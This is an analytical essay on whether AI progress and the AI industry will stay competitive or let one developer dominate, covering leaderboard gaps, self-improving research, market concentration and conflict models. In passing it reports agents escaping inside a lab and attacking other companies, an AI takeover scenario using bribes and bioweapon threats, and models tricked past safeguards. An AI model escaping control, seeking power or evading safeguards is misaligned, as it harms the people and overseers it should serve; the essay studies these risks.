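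Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. Larger advances should attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have citations spread more unequally among its papers. A study in *Science* had found that citations follow the same distribution in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year, and Hanson expected machine learning to fit it too. He acknowledged that researchers might cite the best paper in their field about equally often whether it was a modest improvement or a revolution. Citations would then reflect how papers rank but not how large the advances were. He thought this unlikely, but it seems a serious weakness in the test, because scientists in every field have to cite something.

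Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better without it. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. He also thought it unlikely to arrive without much warning, because innovation is mostly "lots of little things". AI has since progressed far faster than he expected, but several companies have usually made similar advances within months of one another. He was wrong mainly about the speed of progress, rather than about whether it would come in small steps.

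A similar dispute concerns whether advanced AI will take the form of large, general systems or many narrow ones. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019) discusses a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected many narrow services, often from separate firms. Improving AI would be one of those services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a single system trained as a whole would beat a collection of parts at most tasks. Shah's prediction has been more accurate so far, since the leading products are general models that write software, do mathematics and answer questions. But several companies sell such a model, so large systems have not given any one of them a breakthrough that the others couldn't match.

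### Small differences at a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply that works even if every advance is small. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare two nuclear chain reactions. In the first, each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average, and in the second 1.02. The reactions are almost identical, but if each starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 500 generations the first has none left and the second has about 20 million.

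Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chimpanzee's brain is in some ways very like a human's, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. They guess that a similar boundary separates present AIs from ones whose thinking "comes together" well enough to develop their own technologies. If so, a company one small improvement ahead could cross it alone. A commenter under Hanson's post on lumpiness gave the atomic bomb as an example. The many improvements behind it added nothing to the explosive yield until they were combined, when the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons.

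The argument shows that a close race might not stay close, but it doesn't show that such a boundary exists. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may not be one, and that companies may improve their AIs at the same pace. They think this would make little difference, since a group of AIs could also take power.

Their examples from AI are weaker than their example of the chain reaction. They point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each basically alone in their class when they appeared. Others later caught up with both. Crossing a boundary first gives a lasting lead only if it also makes the leader's later progress faster than everyone else's, and ChatGPT's success did not do that for long. The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out the fact that AI companies constantly copy one another's designs, whereas chimpanzees could not examine a human brain and grow one like it.

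### The gaps in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models took the top place between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

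That figure overstates how often one company overtook another, because Epoch counts a change of leader even when a company replaces its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months straight. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change, even one too small to be statistically reliable.

On 16 September 2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so two points are worth roughly seven weeks. Epoch's data from June include more companies, and dividing the gaps by the same pace gives a rough lag for each:

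| Developer | Model | ECI score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order below the top two could easily be different. Two companies were level that month, and several others were perhaps half a year behind. A single score also doesn't show where each company is strong. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but did not lead on software engineering.

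Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would preserve some competition even if all but one closed developer collapsed, because people could still run AIs not far behind the best. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an October 2025 estimate. The average gap in score was eight points, which would be more than six months at 15 points a year, so converting points into months is rough. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter more than most in a conflict.

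These measurements mostly cover models that companies have released. A company can use a better model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. The figure was near zero in February, around $150 in early July and about $600 by late August. His best guess is that the jump came when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers had it about a month before customers did.

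### AI research that feeds on itself

The gaps might not stay this small once AIs do most of the research. Cunningham and his co-authors ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better algorithms. The strength of each link, which economists can try to measure, is the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own if the strengths multiply to more than 1, but if they multiply to less than 1, it slows down unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

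Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year in the data they use, so they set the strength of the link from research to algorithms at 1. The link from algorithms to capability has a strength of 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

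The present figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which puts the strength of the whole loop at about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the return per point is rising. The recent return could therefore be well above 9%, which is an average over more than a year.

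In 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. The answer depends on the return to research. Once AIs do all the research, doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips do twice as much of it. If that extra research more than doubles efficiency again, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it achieves less than a doubling, progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson among studies finding that past software progress was not self-sustaining without extra feedback loops, such as AI helping with the research. Cunningham and colleagues' own rough value for the return to research is exactly 1, the borderline between speeding up and slowing down under full automation, so a modest error in either direction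 would change the answer.

Other feedback loops could make up for a weak return. More capable AI earns money that pays for more chips, and it can improve chip design as well as software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years. But a loop that runs through sales and chip factories is slower than one inside a single company, and much of it would also benefit competitors.

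The laboratories' own figures show AI doing more of the research, though they say less about how much faster research has become:

- Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in research projects with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
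- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because AI can write many useless ones and a hundredfold rise may have started from almost nothing. A survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found that technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. The companies also benefit from appearing close to automating their own research.

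Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power to a problem brings more repetition and waste. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, are less confident. In a note for METR (2026), they reviewed the possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments, and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

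The acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. AIs improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. A company could then pull far ahead in software and mathematics while its AI remained ordinary at running a factory or negotiating with a government. That lead would still be a threat to competitors, because software skills include the ability to break into computers.

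### What has kept rivals close, and whether it would last

AI companies have stayed close in capability partly because they work in much the same way. They build on the same published methods, hire researchers from one another, and buy similar chips. They also learn from each other's products. When OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length before replying, every competitor learned that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model about four months later and published its method.

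Automated research would weaken some of these channels. Today a researcher who changes jobs brings along a good sense of what worked and what failed. If thousands of AI agents ran the experiments, few employees might understand the results well enough to take them to another company. A company could also stop publishing and keep its best model for internal use, which would leave competitors with no product to study. Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that the leading companies would "go quiet" at about this stage.

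A company that keeps its best model secret, however, makes no sales from it, and companies pay for chips with revenue as well as investors' money. The company would also have more to lose from a single theft, because a spy who copied the file containing the AI's trained parameters would get a working researcher rather than a few of its discoveries. Rivals with their own automated researchers would probably rediscover many of the secret ideas, particularly if the AIs had similar training and tried similar things. But under steady doubling or faster growth, a rival that only repeats the leader's discoveries four months later falls further behind in capability.

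Limited chip supply is likely to keep rivals close in capability for longer than shared ideas will, because a company can't copy chips the way it copies software, and chip factories take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. If a thousand brilliant AI researchers need the same chips for their experiments, most of them will have to wait. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so a company with better ideas but no more computing power than its rivals could stall.

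A shortage of chips helps competition only if several companies have similar numbers of them. If one company owned most of the world's supply, the shortage would protect its lead. The shortage also helps only if it limits research, which is uncertain. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for missing computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

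## Whether the AI industry concentrates in a few firms

A company that owned most of the world's chips would have few serious competitors. Large AI firms also benefit from the high cost of developing a model, customers who find it hard to leave, and bundling AI with products people already use. If these advantages are strong enough, Hanson's market of many similarly capable suppliers would shrink to two or three firms.

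### What favours large firms

An AI developer pays once to train a model, but the cost of serving customers grows with every question they ask. If F is the cost of research and training, q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of serving one unit, the average cost of a unit is F/q + c. A firm with more sales spreads F over more units, so it can charge less than a smaller firm and still make a profit.

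Anthropic's accounts, which the company published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, show how large F has become. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion in the first half of the year on computing for training, research and its own use. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, and revenue was $16.29 billion. For each dollar of sales, that is 36 cents for research and training and 15 cents for serving. Suppose other firms charged the same prices, had the same serving costs and needed to spend as much on research:

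| Sales compared with Anthropic's | Research and training, per dollar of sales | Serving, per dollar of sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.33 |
| Equal | $0.36 | $0.15 | $0.51 |
| A third | $1.09 | $0.15 | $1.24 |
| A tenth | $3.64 | $0.15 | $3.79 |

Salaries and marketing would add to this cost. Firms also have to keep spending on research because models go out of date so quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A small firm can survive only by spending much less on research, which usually means following the leading firms.

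It also needs chips, and the leading firms have already reserved many of them. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion by the end of September, nearly all of it for computing. Yet Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it has to compete for computing power with much richer companies, many of which make their own AI models, and that most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Anthropic also warns that public hostility to data centres could restrict its access to electricity.

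Anthropic rents much of its computing power from its competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google own shares in the company, supply it, resell Claude and also sell rival models. Musk's SpaceXAI has agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of capacity, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing or in access to computing. A few cloud companies can therefore considerably influence how many independent developers there are.

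Max von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that agents could make it harder for firms to win over each other's customers. Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He thinks people can switch between AI models fairly easily, because most models now do most tasks about equally well. An agent that has learned someone's preferences and acts through their bank account, calendar and email is harder to replace, because a new one would have to learn the same information again. In principle the old agent could export that information to the new one, so the difficulty of switching depends largely on whether the seller allows this. Von Thun wants governments to require sellers to do so.

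PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) makes a similar case about businesses. Many companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into the systems they use to test and release software. PitchBook's analysts think that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching lasts.

Google includes its Gemini models with Search and Android, Meta puts its Muse agent in WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft puts Copilot in Office. People who already have an assistant on their phone have less reason to look for another. Von Thun adds that these companies restrict competitors' access to their platforms and buy potential challengers. But bundling hasn't kept other firms from growing large so far. OpenAI and Anthropic started without such a platform, and each now has revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year.

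### What keeps the market open

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that many businesses pay for models from several AI companies and that switching is getting easier. Ramp issues corporate payment cards and can see what its customers buy. Businesses that have seen contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic told Ramp's economist that customers have the stronger bargaining position. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time.

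Lock-in by agents also seems to lie mostly in the future. Stevens (2026) argues in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that if agents were working around the clock without direction, businesses' AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than their other activity. But it drops at weekends, much as card spending does. According to Ramp figures quoted in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. This test is indirect, since agents can also work unsupervised on weekdays, and it doesn't cover the personal agents that worry von Thun.

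Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, give customers a cheap alternative. Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to various AI models, sent more than half of its text to open models in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform, according to TechCentral.ie. Developers apparently use cheap models for routine work and pay for the best ones when the task is difficult. Open models therefore limit what a leading firm can charge for ordinary tasks, but have much less effect on its most valuable business.

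Prices have nevertheless fallen fast. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%, TechCentral.ie reports.

Falling prices are good for customers but could leave fewer firms. When products are nearly identical, competition pushes the price towards c, the cost of serving, and no firm earns back F. If Anthropic had halved its prices in the first half of the year without selling any more, its revenue would not have covered even its computing costs. In a long price war, the weaker firms would have to merge, close or find someone to cover their losses. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising revenue,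 but Anthropic has no other business to fund it.

### Why companies stop growing

"The Nature of the Firm" (1937), by the economist Ronald Coase, helps explain why a single company hasn't taken over the whole economy. Buying from another company takes effort, because someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price and enforce the contract. Managing work inside the company also takes effort, and this gets harder as the company grows. Coase argued that a company expands until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying another company to do it.

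Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date. A dispatcher at a delivery company knows which driver is reliable and which road floods, but head office can't collect such details from everyone in time to use them. Hayek thought an economy works better when the people who have this knowledge make the decisions and use prices to learn what others need.

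Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, argued in "AGI will drastically increase economies of scale" (2019) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove much of the inefficiency of large companies. Employees have their own interests, so managers have to monitor them, and departments hide information and fight over budgets. If every worker were a copy of an AI with the same goals as the chief executive, most of these problems would disappear. Companies would keep the advantages of size and could grow far larger. Dai thought a country might even put its whole economy under one AI and outcompete countries that refused. The claim about countries is less convincing, because an inefficient country doesn't go out of business as a firm does, unless it loses a war.

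Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig apply similar reasoning to Hayek's limit in "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025). They argue that AI can turn local know-how into something a company can own and process centrally. As long as only the dispatcher has her knowledge, it makes sense to leave decisions to her, and perhaps to let her own the business. Once an AI has learned the same things from her messages and delivery records, head office can make the decisions instead.

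A good reply, based on Coase's own comparison, is that AI also makes it cheaper to buy from others. If agents can find suppliers, check their work and negotiate contracts in seconds, a small firm can buy what it once had to make, and companies could shrink as easily as grow. Part of Hayek's argument still holds too. Some knowledge doesn't exist until competing firms try different things and customers choose among them, and copies of one AI would tend to try the same things. Dai also assumes that the AIs reliably share the chief executive's aims, which no developer can yet guarantee. If they didn't, a giant company staffed by copies would be much more dangerous than a small one.

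AI may already be weakening the limit that managing people puts on a firm's size. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and its revenue over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million per employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A company with this much revenue per employee can grow a great deal before it has too many staff to manage. But much of the increase probably reflects demand for its product rather than better management.

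### Revenue and market shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an initial public offering (IPO) that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The 2025 figure is more reliable because American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in an IPO filing but not the quarterly ones.

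OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from reports of what it told investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person and adds that the two companies have counted revenue differently in the past. OpenAI's operating loss below comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The shares of businesses are Ramp's figures, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

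| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Businesses on Ramp paying, October 2025 | 16.6% | 40.6% |
| Businesses on Ramp paying, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp counts any business that made a payment during the month, so a company that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $20 million (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Spending is far more concentrated than these shares suggest, since about 1% of the businesses on Ramp account for 80% of all Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's growth has since stalled, and its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at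 About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in business use of AI, but a few firms account for most of that use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic 32% of business use in 2025, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. OpenAI had 50% in 2023. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. OpenAI's share alone contributed 2,500 in 2023. The three shares for 2025 contribute 2,049, and if no other firm was larger than Google, the total for the whole market was below 2,500, so concentration had fallen. It was still above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines.

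Anthropic grew with little help from acquisitions, buying its first company, the developer-tools firm Bun, only in December 2025. But larger companies have bought stakes in Anthropic. At the listing price, Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together invested another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google recovers part of the loss through its stake, so it has a little less reason to compete.

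### Fierce competition or two giants

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that "the leading edge of A.I. has become fiercely competitive". The economist Noah Smith quotes him in an April 2026 Noahpinion essay, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. Smith had held much the same view in December 2025, when he wondered whether AI would become a vital but low-profit business, like airlines. By April he saw two giants, Anthropic and OpenAI, pulling ahead while Meta and xAI fell behind.

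Smith expected demand for cybersecurity to protect the largest AI firms' profits. If thieves use the best AI model to attack a bank, the bank needs one at least as good and will pay almost anything for it. Smith thought the same would happen wherever people use AI against each other, as in lawsuits and financial trading. He feared that a few people could end up with most of the world's purchasing power and, in the extreme case, all of its political power.

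Google's progress since then suggests that the industry has more than two leading firms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in mid-November that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and four below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Anthropic's profits support Smith's view. The company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and fierce competition would normally push that margin down. A shortage of computing power may explain part of the high margin, since customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply.

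Von Thun accepts that the market for agents is competitive today. He wants governments to act anyway, because they regulated search and social media only after a few firms had taken control. For now the evidence fits Furman's description better than von Thun's forecast, but the businesses in Ramp's data have barely begun to use the kind of agent the forecast is about.

### Who can use the strongest models

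A firm can lead its market and still have little power over the state. In February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Financial Express reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI by then, but it could only ask the court to reconsider.

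A firm with few or no customers could also have the strongest model. At least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing already goes to training, research and internal use. A laboratory with enough money from investors could put all of its computing into research, leaving it with no sales and therefore no market share.

Developers have already withheld some AI abilities from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the wide release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at hacking, and planned to use it first to find flaws in critical software. Mythos had reportedly found serious flaws that experts had missed for decades, although Noahpinion notes that some people doubted its abilities. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

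Both companies had good reasons for caution, but their decisions weaken the idea that customers and competitors keep AI in check. A bank outside Anthropic's chosen group could not use Mythos to find the weaknesses that a thief with Mythos would find. Other developers could not study the model closely or train their own AIs to recognise its tricks. If Mythos had turned out to have hidden aims, most of the people trying to stop it would have had only weaker systems to use.

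Naam would rather spread such abilities widely. He worked at Microsoft for thirteen years and argues that AI is not a natural monopoly, because models lack the network effects of an operating system, which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. He thinks several closed developers are much safer than one, and that open-weight models reduce the danger of monopoly further. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He cites a papal bull of 1501 that called for full control over printing because presses could spread evil as well as useful books. Luther's followers soon used printing to challenge the Church.

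Naam argues that people need strong AI to protect their own systems from cyberattacks, and points out that many attackers already get help from closed models by tricking them into bypassing their safeguards. He expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but thinks break-ins will get worse first because attackers adapt faster. That early risk is a reason for a short delay like Anthropic's, which gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same model. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a model indefinitely or to let one company decide who counts as a defender.

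People outside the company would find it hard to overrule such a decision. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. They could tell outsiders more about what an unreleased model can do, but outsiders would still have no comparable model.

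## When a lead is enough to dominate the rest

Even a company with the only model of its kind would have to defeat everyone who opposed it, or frighten them into giving up. Whether it could do so depends on how much its advantage would help in a fight and whether its opponents fight together.

### From advantage to victory

Economists who study conflict often estimate the chance of winning with a simple formula. If one side has resources F1 and the other has F2, the first side wins with probability

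F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

Resources are anything that helps in the struggle, such as soldiers, money or computers running capable AIs. The number m measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the outcome. At m = 0, both sides have an even chance whatever their resources, and at a high m the side with more resources almost always wins.

Suppose a leader with 40 units faces three rivals with 20 each:

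| m | Leader beats a single rival | Leader beats all three united |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 45% |
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% |
| 5 | 97% | 12% |

A high m greatly helps rivals that unite but leaves a rival that fights alone with little chance. At m = 5, the leader would beat all three about 91% of the time if it fought them one at a time without losing any resources, and about 96% if it also took over the resources of each rival it defeated. If the three united, the leader would win 12% of the time, but persuading one of them to change sides would give it 60 units against 40 and raise its chance to 88%.

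An alliance stops helping once the lead is large enough. When capability doubles every month, a four-month lag makes the leader 16 times as capable as each follower. If fighting strength rose in proportion to capability, three united followers would have a combined strength of 3 against the leader's 16, and at m = 5 the leader would win more than 99.9% of the time. In practice strength would rise more slowly, because even a very capable AI needs factories, electricity, and people or robots to carry out its plans.

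The economist Jack Hirshleifer used the same formula in "Anarchy and Its Breakdown" (1995) to ask when rivals can live side by side without a ruler. In his model, the formula gives each side's share of the resources they fight over, and each side divides what it holds between production and fighting. He found two conditions for a stable balance. The value of m must be low enough (below 1 in his basic model) that extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns, and every side must have enough income to survive.

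To illustrate the first condition, suppose both sides spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and one side starts with 60% of the total, or 1.5 times what the other has. At m = 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.22 after one round and 1.11 after two, so the sides move towards equality. At m = 2, the ratio rises to 2.25 and then to 5.1, which takes the leader's share from 60% to 84%.

When m is above 1, the weaker sides are safe only if they keep combining against whoever is ahead. European states did this against Napoleon, but he beat several coalitions before one beat him, and the wars lasted over a decade. If the first coalition against a fast-improving AI failed, its opponents might not get a second attempt.

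The formula also gives attackers and defenders equal weight, but in real conflicts one side often has an advantage. Under an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If each of the defender's units counts as three, a single rival with 20 units is as hard to beat as all three were together, and the leader's chance at m = 5 drops to 12% even without an alliance. If each of the attacker's units counts as three instead, the leader beats all three rivals 97% of the time, even when they unite. The offence-defence balance can therefore matter as much as the number of competitors.

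### What resistance needs

OpenAI's founders relied on a version of the competition argument in 2015, when they planned to share their research widely. Altman compared AIs to people, most of whom are good and can together contain someone like Dr. Evil. In a remark quoted in Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, he said he expected many AIs to restrain the few bad ones and doubted that any single system would be "a billion times more powerful than anything else".

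The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in "Should AI Be Open?". He imagined a group of thinkers in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, though a small mistake destroys a hemisphere, and they post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but everyone dies within a week. Alexander argued that openness lets the most careless person set the pace. He thought openness made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control.

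Altman has been right so far that several developers would stay close, and OpenAI stopped publishing its best models long ago. But the two men also disagreed about defence. For good AIs to contain a bad one, people or AIs have to notice the attack in time, act together, and have an effective defence they can afford. Car-part bombs don't meet the last condition, since owning one doesn't protect anybody from a neighbour's. An engineered disease might not meet it either, because an attacker needs only one effective virus and the defenders have to protect billions of people.

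Outsiders were slow to learn that agents had escaped inside OpenAI in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes to May, the attacks on other companies to July, and OpenAI's public account of them to the end of July. The public did not learn until August that the events were much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien are campaigning against advanced AI and tell the story accordingly, but if their dates are right, outsiders knew nothing for about two months. A company that wanted to hide an advantage could presumably keep it secret for longer.

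Members of an alliance find it hard to act together because each would like the others to bear the burden. An attacker can make it harder by rewarding some members for staying out, and one defection can reverse the odds, as the example with 40 and 20 units showed. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI takeover, included this tactic in a scenario he described in a 2023 interview (Metacast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*). His AI offers technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate with it and threatens the rest with biological weapons.

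The best recent evidence on how hard defence is comes from computer security, and it is mixed. In a passage reprinted in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, economists at the International Monetary Fund wrote in May 2026 that AI was changing how financial institutions deal with weaknesses in their software, but also amplifying threats wherever "the offensive capabilities of intruders outpace defenses". Yudkowsky and his co-authors say Anthropic's Mythos model can hack at the level of a nation-state. They describe Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April, as an attempt to prevent a security crisis.

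Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, and each repair is permanent. However, a repair has to reach every machine, and an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot to update. This supports Naam's forecast that attackers will gain first and defenders later. The July break-ins are consistent with attackers gaining first, but it is too soon for good evidence that defenders will gain later. A steady stream of better models could keep attackers ahead.

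### Striking before the leader is ready

Rivals who doubt they could resist a finished system have a reason to attack before anyone finishes it. Political scientists have studied this problem in wars between states. James Fearon pointed out in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) that war destroys things of value, so there should always be a way to divide the disputed goods that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to agree is that a country growing stronger can't commit to honouring an agreement later.

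Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each would win half the time, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. In two years the rising country will win 90% of the time. The declining country could then expect only 10 − 10 = 0 from a war and would have to accept almost any offer. Both would gain from a treaty today that permanently gave the declining country 45 and its rival 55, but nothing would force the rising country to keep to it. The declining country therefore does better by fighting now. The rising country can offer concessions before power shifts, but "War as a Commitment Problem" (Robert Powell, 2006) shows that these can't be enough to prevent war if the shift is large and fast compared with the cost of war.

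An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of such a shift. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, especially if the leading country will not or cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Foresight Institute adds that a government that expects a rival's AI to take over the world has a reason to attack even if no such AI can be built.

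"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a way to turn this danger into a source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and the threat of sabotage would deter each of them from making one. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The paper recommends that governments agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.

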